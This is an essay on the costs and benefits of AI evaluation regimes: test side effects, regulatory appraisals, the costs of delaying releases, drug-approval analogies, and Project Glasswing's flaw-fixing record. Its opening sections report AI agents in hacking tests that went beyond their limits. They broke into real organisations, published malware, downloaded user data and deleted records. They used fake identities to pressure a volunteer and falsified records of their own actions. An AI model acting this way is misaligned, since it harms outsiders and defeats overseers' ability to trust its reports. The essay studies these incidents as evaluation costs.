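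The agents also damaged the evaluation itself by falsifying parts of the record of their own actions, though only on a small scale, in about 7% of the transcripts that the investigators checked. A tester who finds such falsification has to pay to recheck the other transcripts, just as a laboratory that finds forged results has to recheck its other samples.

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment from it. The company gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. It could remove non-public information from their report, but they say they noted any important removals. Their remit did not cover a related break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure or the cost of the attack on Hugging Face. To estimate that cost, an economist would need to know how long Hugging Face's staff spent on repairs, what its customers lost, and what OpenAI paid for its own inquiry. OpenAI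 published that inquiry on the same day as their report (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

OpenAI's disclosure of the attack led Anthropic to search its own records. In Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company disclosed three cases in which its Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during tests, and it later found a fourth. In all four, the instructions told Claude that it had no internet access, but an error in the set-up had left the connection open. Anthropic describes the consequences:

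- Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to get into a security company's database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.
- An unreleased research model broke into outside accounts, then stopped when it recognised that they were real.
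- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abandon its task.

Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and missed the fourth incident. It then widened the search to 481 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed 9.2 million of those more closely. METR is also investigating, under an agreement that runs for at least eight weeks.

In July, agents in an AISI hacking test took unauthorised action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). In the worst case, an agent created fake identities to pressure a volunteer to accept malicious code, but the volunteer refused. The institute stopped the tests within an hour of the alarm and has found no resulting harm.

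AISI's ten runs in 122 is about one in 12, while Anthropic's first scan found six harmful runs in about 141,000, or one in 23,500. AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access and used some of the most capable models available, and errors in some of its instructions made the task look impossible by legitimate means. The rate of side effects evidently depends heavily on how testers set up the test, so a single average for "AI evaluation" would mean little.

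An appraisal could price this harm like any other side effect. If one testing programme in 100 led to a break-in that cost outsiders $5 million, the expected harm would be $50,000 per programme, more than the leaderboard's entire computing bill.

Whether harm from hacking tests counts as a cost of an evaluation regime also depends on the comparator. Developers run these tests partly to improve their products and would run some of them without any regime, so only harm from tests they run because the regime requires them is an extra cost. This harm counts particularly because testers switch off safeguards that protect the public in ordinary use. Anthropic found that the safeguards on one of its released models would have blocked the three main incidents.

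Prevention costs money as well. AISI is adding live monitoring and tighter limits on internet access, and Anthropic now sets requirements for outside partners that run its unreleased models without safeguards. Restricting internet access can also make a test less realistic, since real attackers use it.

### The European Commission's appraisal of the AI Act

Two public authorities have published appraisals of AI rules that require testing or assessment. The European Commission published its appraisal with its 2021 proposal for the AI Act, which set requirements for high-risk systems, such as software that helps employers choose whom to hire. The appraisal does not cover the Act's separate duties for the most powerful general-purpose models, which were added later.

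The European Commission estimated the hours each requirement would take and multiplied them by a standard wage. It assumed an average AI system that costs €170,000 to develop.

| Requirement | Cost per system | How the Commission treated it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quality of data | €2,763 | Counted, after a deduction |
| Documentation | €4,390 | Counted, after a deduction |
| Information for users | €3,627 | Counted, after a deduction |
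| Robustness and accuracy | €10,733 | Left out for companies that follow normal business practice |
| Human oversight | €7,764 | Listed separately, as a cost to the system's user |

The three items the Commission counted come to roughly €10,000 per system. It took off about a third for work that companies would do anyway, which left €6,000 to €7,000. Across all high-risk systems, it estimated the cost at €100 million to €500 million by 2025, plus around €100 million for checking compliance. Each member state would also need between one and 25 full-time supervisory staff.

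The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2021) lists safer products, protection of fundamental rights, legal certainty and greater public trust as benefits, but gives none of them a monetary value. The Commission compared five policy options and called its choice proportionate, but readers cannot calculate a net benefit from these figures.

The largest item in the table, robustness and accuracy, is also the closest to what AI evaluators do. The Commission left out its cost, reasoning that a competent company already makes sure its product works. This is correct if companies do test that thoroughly. But in that case the rule brings no benefit from better testing, so an appraisal that leaves out the cost should leave out the benefit too.

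The omission also seems to explain a well-known disagreement about compliance costs. DataGuidance's *Study for European Commission estimates AI regulation compliance to cost 17%* (2021) reported the headline figure of 17% from the Commission's support study, whereas the Commission's appraisal gives 4–5%. All five items together come to €29,277, which is 17% of €170,000, so both percentages appear to come from the same estimates. Haataja and Bryson (2021), in *What costs should we expect from the EU's AI Act?*, noted that the Commission had left out some of the study's cost categories.

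Critics gave much higher estimates. Mueller, in *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, put the cost to a small or medium-sized company with a high-risk system at up to €400,000. Most of that was for a quality management system, a set of documented procedures for controlling how a company makes its products. Voss (2022), a member of the European Parliament, calculated that €400,000 would take 40% of the profit of a firm with a turnover of €10 million and a 10% margin. That is correct for a single year, but setting up a quality management system is a one-off expense.

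CEPS (2021), a research institute that helped write the support study, replied that only a company without a quality system would have to pay for a new one, which would cost €193,000 to €330,000, plus €71,400 a year to maintain. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021), Commission staff had excluded this cost on the grounds that most companies making AI systems already had a quality system. That may be true of a medical device maker, but it is doubtful for a new software company with a dozen employees. The appraisal should have shown the two cases separately, as NICE asks its assessors to do for subgroups of patients.

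### California's appraisal

California's privacy agency tried to estimate both the costs and the benefits of its draft rules, which would require businesses to audit their cybersecurity, assess risks before using personal data in certain ways, and let people opt out of some automated decisions. In *Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment*, Behnke, Chang and colleagues (2024) estimated that the rules would directly cost businesses $3.5 billion in the first year. They also modelled the effects on the wider economy, including 98,000 fewer jobs at first, and estimated the costs of a looser and a stricter version of the rules.

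The California Privacy Protection Agency (2024) counted only one benefit of the rules, a reduction in cybercrime, which it valued at $1.5 billion in 2027 and an average of almost $19 billion a year over ten years. It could not find reliable data to price the benefits to consumers, such as less discrimination, so the total leaves out fairer treatment, the main benefit that people might expect from limits on automated decisions. The rules on automated decisions accounted for $0.8 billion of the first-year cost, and risk assessments for $0.2 billion.

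Genest and Williams (2024), in *Comments on August 2024 CPPA SRIA*, criticized the appraisal on behalf of the California Chamber of Commerce, whose members would have to pay. Their main finding was that Behnke and colleagues had miscalculated annual growth rates by dividing the total growth in each type of cybercrime loss between 2016 and 2023 by the number of years, then compounding the result. Losses from corporate data breaches, for example, had grown about 6.3-fold. Dividing the increase by eight gives 66% a year, but 66% compounded over the seven years of growth would have been a 35-fold increase. The correct rate is 30%. With correct rates for every type of crime, the projected losses of California businesses in 2036 fall from $105.2 billion to $9.2 billion.

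The critics were right about this, but the rules may still be worth their cost. The appraisal multiplied reported losses by five, to allow for unreported crime, and assumed that the rules would prevent 12.6% of the total. If both assumptions hold, accepting the critics' point lowers the estimated benefit in 2036 from about $66 billion to $5.8 billion, still well above the average annual cost of $1.08 billion. Without the multiplication by five, the benefit is about $1.2 billion, and the rules roughly break even.

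The appraisal's result then depends almost entirely on the 12.6% figure. Genest and Williams traced it to an IBM report on what makes data breaches more expensive, which did not test whether audits prevent them. They also noted that a study in the appraisal's bibliography found no evidence that strong audits led to fewer successful attacks. Models of medical tests often rely on similarly weak evidence that testing improves outcomes.

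Genest and Williams also pointed out that Behnke and colleagues were inconsistent. In estimating the cost of risk assessments, Behnke and colleagues assumed that existing law already required businesses to drop most of the projects an assessment would stop, yet they credited the same assessments with large savings when estimating the benefits. Genest and Williams' complaints about missing costs are harder to judge, because they give few figures for lost innovation or for companies that might leave the state.

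These sums all refer to the 2024 draft. The agency approved a narrower version in July 2025, according to Metaverse Law's *CCPA Draft Regulations Sent for Final Approval* (2025).

### Paying more than once

Several organisations often pay for the same AI test. A developer runs a benchmark, a university group repeats part of it, an auditor runs it again and a journalist checks the result. The Hugging Face article attributes this partly to how people publish results. Most give a single score, without enough detail about the settings, instructions and individual attempts for the next team to build on. The EvalEval Coalition has created a common format for complete results, and it argues that using each expensive result twice would save more than all methods of shortening tests combined.

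Some repeated testing is worth paying for because it can catch errors. If four organisations share one faulty set of results, none of them can use it to find the fault, just as a doctor can't catch a first test's mistakes with a second test that repeats them. An outside tester who only reads the developer's files also can't tell whether the developer left something out.

A compromise would be for one organisation to share its full results and for the others to repeat a random sample. If four organisations each ran the eight-repeat version of the leaderboard's tests, they would spend $1.28 million in total. If one ran everything and the other three each repeated a tenth, they would spend $416,000, about a third as much. The sample would not catch every error, but a developer could not know in advance which results the others would check. Organisations would have to restrict who sees some of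 the files, because developers could train models on published questions and criminals could use a detailed record of a successful attack.

Legal duties also overlap. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) advises companies to check whether their existing security audits and European data protection assessments can help meet California's requirements. *Simplifying European AI Regulation* (2025) calls for clearer boundaries between the AI Act and the EU's rules for particular industries, so that companies don't face double regulation.

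A country's new rules look cheap when they overlap with other countries' rules, because an economist appraising them is right to count only the cost of the work they add to what other countries already require. If every country's economists do this, no appraisal includes the cost of the shared work.

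## Evidence on the cost of delaying release

Most of the costs counted so far are for computing, staff and paperwork. An evaluation regime can also delay the release of a useful model, and people go without its benefits in the meantime. For a widely used model, that loss could be much larger than the cost of testing.

### When testing causes delay

Testing a model does not always delay its release. After training, the developer also has to build products around the model, find enough chips to serve customers and write documentation. Tests that run alongside slower work are not on the critical path, which consists of the steps that would delay the release if they took longer.

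Suppose the other preparations take 30 days and testing takes 20, and both start on the same day. The tests delay nothing. If testing takes 35 days, the release slips by five days. If the testers finish on day 20 but have found a dangerous ability, and engineers need 25 days to repair the model, the release slips by 15 days. With T for testing, R for repairs and P for other preparations:

Delay = max(0, T + R − P)

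Time spent on repairs counts toward the total delay under an evaluation regime, because the regime includes the rule for acting on results. But if the developer would have made the same repairs without the regime, they add no delay relative to the comparator.

The LungIMPACT trial found the same pattern in hospitals, where faster X-ray reports did not lead to significantly faster diagnoses. Assuming that each extra hour of reporting time delayed diagnosis by an hour would have been a serious mistake, and one that is just as easy to make about AI testing.

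Delays can also add up. If developers must wait 60 days before using each new model to build the next one, five such waits put the sixth model 300 days behind. But if research carries on as before and every release comes six weeks late, users stay six weeks behind.

### Delays in 2026

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. Under the order, agencies were to design a voluntary framework for models with advanced hacking abilities. Developers could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The section establishing the framework cannot be used to create a mandatory licence. A developer could use the 30 days to finish its own preparations, so the extra delay might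 be anywhere from zero to 30 days.

The lobbying firm BGR reports that an earlier draft, which the president rejected in May, allowed 90 days, and that some industry officials wanted 14. None of the three periods seems to be based on a published estimate of the harm from a day's delay or of what testers could find in that day. The Congressional Research Service, in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), warned that the review might be too short to identify the risks, and noted that agencies had to fund the work from existing budgets. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes that independent research centres check the government's assessments. It accepts that this would take extra time and resources but calls the cost manageable because the centres already have the staff, contracts and secure buildings, which addresses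 the expense but not the added delay.

Outsiders would struggle to count the days of delay. The White House finalised the framework in August, but CBS News reported on 10 September that the framework was still unpublished.

The first delay at the government's request came before the framework existed. In late June, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government wanted the company's next model, GPT-5.6, to go first to a short list of partners, with officials approving access "customer by customer" (Stan, *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release*, 2026). The preview began on 26 June with 20 partners, according to The Stack, which cited Bloomberg. The public got the model 13 days later, on 9 July.

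OpenAI complied, but in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) it objected to making such a process permanent. It said the restriction kept the best tools from users, developers, businesses, cyber defenders and partners abroad. Most of the loss fell on these groups and on OpenAI, which had fewer customers to charge. Nobody seems to have estimated the total. Some of the time was useful. OpenAI kept testing during the preview, and Stan reports in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 after US government approval* (2026) that Altman said the company made "many changes" during its talks with officials.

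OpenAI's prices give a rough idea of one part of the cost. The middle version of GPT-5.6 performed about as well as the previous model, GPT-5.5, at half the price. A business spending $10,000 a month on GPT-5.5 could have saved $5,000 a month by switching, so waiting 13 days cost it about $2,100. Only part of that is a loss to society, because any saving that would have come out of OpenAI's profit stayed with OpenAI.

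Withdrawing a model after release is harder on customers than delaying its release. On 12 June the US government told Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, Anthropic switched them off for everyone, although older models stayed available. Capacity's *Fable 5 return imminent as Trump administration softens stance* (2026) describes businesses scrambling for alternatives. Fortune (2026) reported that global access to Fable 5 returned after about two weeks, roughly as long as the public had to wait for GPT-5.6. But Fable 5's customers had already built the model into their work, so they faced the expense of a sudden change as well as the loss of access. If a few extra days of testing prevent a withdrawal like this, they may save users money.

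Anthropic imposed the longest of these delays on itself. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had delayed its next model by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the first main stage of building a model. The company wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment. A later start delays release by the same amount only if the company can't make up the time, though some headlines described the postponement as a delayed release. Anthropic could also use the idle chips for something else.

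Two other delays came closer to release. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers, which detect harmful requests, were not yet good enough. It had also limited its own employees' use of one model while it strengthened monitoring. The pause on general release is a clear example of test results postponing benefits to the public.

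Anthropic bears part of the cost of the delay through lost sales and research time, and its customers bear the rest. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company is also moving more than 100 employees from building models to safety and security work. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" when American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, but the press reports contain no estimate in money. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened after the announcement, so investors evidently did not see the delay as a disaster. But one morning's trading in a company that had been listed for less than two weeks is poor evidence of what the delay cost, and even a share price that perfectly reflected the cost to Anthropic would leave out the cost to users.

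Amodei also proposed a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before developers could use a significantly more powerful model to advance the next one. Anthropic will try 14 days. The waiting period is meant to slow this process, but the delays add up from one model to the next, so society could eventually lose far more from them than from a single six-week pause.

### What a week of delay costs users

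Most people pay little or nothing for chatbots, so a company's revenue is a poor guide to what its users would lose from a delay. Economists instead try to measure consumer surplus, the difference between what a product is worth to people and what they pay for it.

Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, asked a sample of American users whether they would give up all AI tools for a month in exchange for money. Each person got a single offer, which the researchers drew at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500. The share of people who refuse at each amount forms a demand curve, and the area under it is the average value of a month's access. Multiplying by the number of users and by 12 gives the annual consumer surplus:

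$124.50 × 115.3 million × 12 = about $172 billion

Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025) quotes an article by Collis and Brynjolfsson that estimates the consumer surplus from AI at $97 billion for 2024, compared with about $7 billion in US revenue. Slides from Ivey Business School show that this estimate is based on 82.3 million users at $98 a month. The estimate for July 2025 was $116 billion, with 98.8 million users and the same monthly average. The latest update, Nguyen's *What is generative AI worth?*, puts the surplus at $183 billion in July 2026.

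These averages depend heavily on a minority of users. The median user in March 2026 would have given up AI for a month for $11.48, but 12% of people refused even $500, and they account for about $60 of the $124.50 average. Brynjolfsson and colleagues capped each valuation at $500, which they rightly call conservative. Their fitted curve falls so slowly that raising the cap to $1,000 would add at least $50 to the average, and with no cap the average would be infinite. The true figure could therefore be much higher, but we can't tell from the survey by how much. People may also answer differently when they don't expect to actually give up the product.

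AI tools are worth about $183 billion a year to American users, or about $3.5 billion a week. The weekly figure is what users would lose if every AI tool were unavailable for a week, which no evaluation regime would cause. When a developer postpones a new model, people keep using the old one or switch to a competitor's, so they lose only the new model's gain over the best available alternative. In the same way, assessors credit a new medical test only with its improvement on the comparator.

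The gain from a new model is probably a small fraction of the total value users get from AI. Suppose, with invented figures, that the model would make AI tools 5% more valuable to its users and that its developer has a third of the market. A week's delay then costs American users $3.5 billion × 0.05 × ⅓, or about $59 million. The one-third figure should be smaller if competitors offer equally good models. The survey suggests that many people see the tools as interchangeable, since users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude did not value AI significantly differently.

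The growth in value to users gives another estimate of the cost of delay. Between July 2025 and March 2026, the average value per user rose by $26.50 a month, or $36.7 billion a year across all users. If better models caused the whole increase, each of those 35 weeks of progress added about $1 billion a year, or $20 million a week. If the industry always released its models one week late, users would therefore lose about $20 million every week. If it always released them six weeks late, they would lose about $120 million every week.

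Better models were probably not the only cause, because people also learned to use the tools and new users joined. From March to July 2026, the value per user fell slightly, although developers kept releasing models. Taken literally, the same calculation would give progress over those months a negative value. A survey could measure the value of progress more directly by offering people money to go back to last month's model for four weeks. Nobody seems to have published one, though it would need only one change to Brynjolfsson and colleagues' question.

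Workplace experiments can measure the gain from newer models more directly. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) reports an experiment on consulting, data analysis and management tasks. Each year of progress in the leading models cut task time by about 10.7%, though apparently only for well-defined analytical and managerial work. At that rate, someone who spends ten hours a week on such tasks and always uses a model six weeks out of date loses about eight minutes a week. At $60 an hour, that is $8 a week per worker, or $8 million a week for a million workers.

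None of these figures includes the value of new scientific discoveries, which the consumer survey explicitly excludes. If a delayed model would have helped researchers find a treatment several weeks earlier, that benefit could matter more than all the time saved in offices. The figures also leave out the harm that AI does to people who don't use it, which counts in favor of delay.

### What drug approval shows

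Economists have studied delays to medicines for much longer than delays to AI releases. With drugs, as with AI models, a regulator checking for harm can make people wait for something useful, and the patients who would have benefited from an earlier decision are hard to identify.

After the drug thalidomide caused severe birth defects, a 1962 US law began requiring companies to prove that new drugs worked. The law also stopped drugs from going on sale automatically if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did not object in time. Sam Peltzman, in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), used data on drug introductions before 1962 to predict that companies would have introduced about 41 new drugs a year without the law, compared with the roughly 16 a year they did introduce.

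The loss would have mattered less if the missing drugs had been useless, but Peltzman found little sign that the law had raised the average quality of new drugs. One of his tests was whether new drugs kept their sales once doctors had experience of them. Weighing the lost innovation against the avoided waste, he estimated that the net loss to patients was equivalent to a 5–10% tax on all prescriptions.

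This estimate depends on the prediction of what would have happened without the law. Companies might have become more cautious after thalidomide anyway, and easy discoveries might have been running out. Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas later found that the productivity of drug research had also fallen in Britain, though less steeply, which suggests that the law caused only part of the American decline. Peltzman's study is still useful for AI because he counted drugs that never arrived as well as late ones. Expensive evaluation might also lead some developers to abandon a model, and an economist who measured only the delay of released models would miss that.

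Thirty years later, Congress tried to speed up approval without lowering the standard of proof. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, companies paid fees that the FDA used to hire more reviewers, and the agency promised to finish most reviews by set deadlines. *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2008) estimated how much sooner drugs reached the market and what their earlier sales were worth to patients and companies. Its estimate of the total gain was $14 billion to $31 billion, which it converted into 140,000 to 310,000 years of life.

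They then estimated an extreme upper bound on the harm by attributing to the faster reviews all the damage from drugs that companies had submitted under the new system and later withdrew for safety reasons. This came to about 56,000 years of life lost. The lowest estimate of the benefit was two and a half times as large.

An AI regime could copy the use of fees to pay for more testers, better software and more computing, which can shorten a review without removing any tests. If a week's delay costs users anything like $59 million, a regime should spend a great deal on extra capacity before it makes them wait longer. Extra money can't shorten every step, though, because some tests require observing a model's behaviour over a long period, and adding testers doesn't speed up the engineers' repairs.

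The deadlines are less reassuring. Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn (2008), in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, found that FDA approvals bunched together in the two months before a deadline. They compared the drugs approved in those months with drugs approved at other times:

| Later problem | Odds ratio for drugs approved just before a deadline | 95% confidence interval |
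| --- | --- | --- |
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 5.5 | 1.3 to 27.8 |
| New warning of the most serious kind | 4.4 | 1.2 to 20.5 |
| Manufacturer stopped selling at least one form of the drug | 3.3 | 1.5 to 7.5 |

The intervals are wide because few drugs had such problems, and FDA staff disputed the data in a letter to the same journal. Difficult drugs may also take longer to review and so end up near the deadline, in which case the rush did not cause all the problems. The finding is compatible with the study by Philipson and colleagues, because faster reviews can be good on average even if reviewers make more mistakes in the last weeks before a deadline.

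Short deadlines are a worry for AI, where outside testers sometimes get only days with a model. A limit of "up to 30 days" stops a government from holding back a release indefinitely. But if testers find something suspicious on day 29, they need a way to get more time, so that the deadline doesn't determine the result.

Drug trials conventionally allow a useless drug at most a 2.5% chance of passing. A stricter limit lets fewer useless drugs through but rejects more good ones, or makes companies run larger and longer trials. Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, calculated the limit that would minimise the expected harm to patients from both kinds of error. For pancreatic cancer, which is usually fatal and has few good treatments, the best limit was 23.9% to 27.8%. For prostate cancer it was 1.2% to 1.5%, stricter than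 the convention.

By the same reasoning, a single rule would not suit every AI model, but the harms from delay and release differ. Patients with a deadly disease may die while they wait, so urgency favours a lenient standard. People waiting for an AI model usually miss out on a modest improvement, while the worst harm from its release may fall on people who never chose to use it. That favours strict tests for the most dangerous abilities and quick tests for everything else. Peltzman's work does not justify releasing AI faster, because a missed danger might do far more harm.

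### Economic models of waiting

Drug studies can use decades of records, but the worst harms of AI have not happened yet, so economists also use theoretical models to work out when delaying release makes sense.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy in which many sectors can switch from an old technology to a faster-growing new one. The new technology may be harmful, and society learns over time whether it is. If it is, some of the sectors that have adopted it can't switch back. The best policy in the model is to adopt gradually, usually slowly at first and faster as time passes without evidence of harm.

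In a simplified example with two periods, suppose a new AI model brings $100 million of benefit in each period but has a 5% chance of being harmful and causing $1.5 billion of damage in each period that people use it. After the first period, everyone learns whether the model is harmful. A developer that waits releases the model in the second period only if it is safe. Releasing it now adds $100 million of benefit in the first period, minus expected damage of 0.05 × $1.5 billion = $75 million. If the developer can always withdraw a harmful model, releasing now is better by $25 million.

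Suppose there is a 30% chance that a harmful model can't be withdrawn, perhaps because someone has copied it, in which case it does a net $1.4 billion of damage in the second period. The expected cost is 0.05 × 0.3 × $1.4 billion = $21 million, and the advantage of releasing now shrinks to $4 million. If the technology grows fast enough to double both benefits and damage in the second period, the expected cost becomes $42 million, and waiting is better by $17 million.

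That last step is a simple version of Acemoglu and Lensman's most surprising result. When damage is large and grows in proportion to a technology's productivity, faster productivity growth can mean that society should adopt the technology more slowly. Rapid progress makes an irreversible mistake more damaging, although people usually cite it as a reason not to wait because it also increases the benefits from each week of use.

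In this model, waiting helps only because people learn something in the meantime. If a danger would show up only in use, people would know no more about it after delaying an AI model's release for a month. This is a good reason to prefer delays that testers can use to learn more. It is also a reason to favour partial release, since a developer may learn about a danger from a few customers while it can still withdraw the AI model.

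In Acemoglu and Lensman's economic model, companies adopt a new technology too quickly when they don't pay for all the damage they cause. Applying the same rule to every sector helps but is generally not enough to fix this, because the risk differs between sectors. Letting an AI model draft advertisements while keeping it out of power stations may therefore be better than making every sector wait equally long. This works only if developers can control who uses the AI model and for what.

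*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (João Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles, 2023) models developers who are uncertain how much harm an algorithm will do to other people and can pay to test it before release. Developers also have limited liability, which caps what they pay for damage. Requiring official approval or tests does not produce the best outcome for society, because a developer that doesn't pay for harm to others still has a reason to build something too risky and to release it whenever the rules allow. When testing is cheap, however, mandatory testing combined with liability comes close to the best outcome.

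Liability and testing each make up for a weakness in the other. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing $100 billion of damage, and its developer has $10 billion. The expected damage is $1 billion, but the developer expects to pay only $100 million, so liability is ten times too weak. If tests can catch any model that would do more than $10 billion of damage, the developer can afford to pay for whatever harm remains, and liability becomes an effective deterrent.

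The cost of testing includes any delay it causes, so a test that costs $1 million to run but postpones a popular model by three weeks may not meet the condition that testing is cheap. The result also depends on courts being able to identify the AI model that caused the harm, which could be difficult after a cyberattack.

### Rivals and defenders

These models mostly treat the decision as one society makes as a whole, but a single developer or country that waits has to consider what others do. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wants the field to slow down but rejects a full stop, partly to keep authoritarian states from building powerful AI first.

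Some evidence suggests that the competition is close. Anthropic had its Mythos-class models in February 2026 but did not release them generally until June, and Amodei thinks the company probably lost a significant part of a several-month lead through this delay, as Constantin reports in *I take responsibility* (2026). In October, Anthropic said that a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. On that measure, Anthropic's lead lasted about eight months, half of which had passed before the general release.

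A company can lose more from a delay than society does. If customers move from Anthropic to OpenAI during a delay, OpenAI gains the revenue that Anthropic loses, and the customers lose only the difference between the two products. An appraisal should leave out revenue that moves from one company to another. The loss of a company's lead matters to everyone else if the company that catches up is less careful, or if a hostile government gets an ability before other countries can defend themselves against it.

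If customers can easily get an equally dangerous model elsewhere, they lose little when one developer delays release, but the delay protects nobody. A rule that covers every domestic developer avoids this problem within a country. The American framework is voluntary, so a developer that declines to take part can gain customers from one that waits. Neither approach binds developers abroad. The argument that delay helps foreign rivals catch up is strongest when they are only weeks behind. When they are a year behind, a month's delay leaves most of the lead.

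A model that finds flaws in software is useful both to attackers and to the people who repair it, so giving defenders early access can reduce the damage when everyone else gets the model. If defenders fix 10% of the remaining flaws each week, they will have fixed 19% after 14 days, about 36% after 30 days and about 74% after 90 days. They would fix 10% of the original flaws in the first week but less than 3% in the thirteenth, while users waiting for access would lose roughly the same amount each week. Even when a head start is valuable, releasing the model eventually becomes better than waiting longer.

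The 14, 30 and 90 days in the argument over Executive Order 14409, however, were limits on the government's access to a model before trusted partners received it. Hospitals, banks and software companies can start repairing their own systems only when they get the model, and the order sets no minimum time between then and the public release. Government testers may find some flaws earlier, and the order set up a clearinghouse to coordinate repairs, but a longer government review does not by itself give most defenders more time.

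Delaying release can even hurt cyber defenders. OpenAI complained that the restricted preview of GPT-5.6 kept the model from them, and with about 20 partners, the preview must have excluded nearly all of them. If attackers already have a comparable model, the excluded defenders are worse off for every day they wait. A delay helps defenders when the right people have access and attackers don't, so who gets access may matter more than how long the delay lasts.

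## Evidence that AI evaluations avert harm

Testing and delay are justified only if they prevent harm. For an AI evaluation regime, linked evidence must show that test results change decisions about the model and that those decisions reduce harm. The evidence that results change decisions is fairly good, but the evidence that those decisions reduce harm is poor, and the best studies cited for it measure something else.

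### Claude Mythos Preview

Claude Mythos Preview is the best-documented case of a test result changing a decision. *The Deferral Trap*, from the University of Maryland, recounts that on 7 April 2026 Anthropic published a 244-page system card (a developer's report on how it tested a model) for Mythos Preview, which it did not intend to release. Although Mythos Preview was a general-purpose model, it had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic concluded that a general release would be irresponsible.

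Instead, Anthropic gave access to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software. This programme, Project Glasswing, let them repair flaws in their software before attackers had a comparable tool. Anthropic explained in a 22 May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), that no developer, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse of such a model.

The programmer Willison (2026) sided with Anthropic on the day of the announcement, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*. The security expert Schneier (2026) called the programme "a fantastic PR move" in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* and denied that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do.

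On that last point, the outside evidence mostly favours Anthropic. AISI reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of its simulated network attacks. While testing the model, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6. Publicity may well have been a motive too, but Anthropic gave up about two months of sales to the public.

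The end of the restriction is harder to assess. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026), Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations and said it had not yet developed the safeguards it needed for a general release. It put models of this class on general release the same month. Outsiders have little way of judging whether the safeguards had improved enough in that time.

### How many flaws defenders fixed

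By 22 May, Anthropic's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, mostly in their own software, but Anthropic did not report how many they had fixed. The record is better for open-source software, which anyone may use and volunteers often maintain. Anthropic has scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and publishes a running list of the results. The later figures below come from *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) by VulnCheck, a security company that tracks the list, and the number of fixes in May comes from The Hacker News (2026).

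| | Late May | 8 September | 2 November |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Fixed | 97 | 202 | 217 |
| Share fixed | 0.4% | 0.8% | 0.6% |

These percentages are very low partly because most of the possible flaws are still unchecked. Of the 5,276 that Anthropic has listed publicly and that are neither duplicates nor withdrawn, 4% have been fixed. By May, maintainers had fixed 75 (14%) of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them.

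The list also omits many fixes. Mozilla's 271 fixes exceed the 217 on the list, so it must leave out some of what partners fixed in their own code. VulnCheck itself traced 442 published flaws to Anthropic, about twice as many as the list marks as fixed. Even so, the list gained almost 12,000 possible flaws but only 15 fixes between September and November.

The delay comes from people having to check each report and write a repair. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Anthropic had manually reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 possible flaws by October. Some maintainers have asked Anthropic to slow down. Others agreed to take unchecked reports in bulk, which moves the checking to them. The maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, received 45 reports. Of the first 25 to get a verdict, 19 were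 not security flaws and six were minor. One project may not be typical, but these false alarms took up a volunteer's time. As in the LungIMPACT trial, making the first step faster did little to speed up the slower steps after it.

A fixed flaw is also only an intermediate outcome, because attackers might never have used it. VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 published flaws. It takes this as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger, but the number would also be low if the programme got flaws fixed before attackers found them. Anthropic reports that a partner prevented one loss, a fraudulent $1.5 million bank transfer that Mythos Preview helped to detect, though another fraud detection tool might have caught it too.

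### Other results that changed decisions

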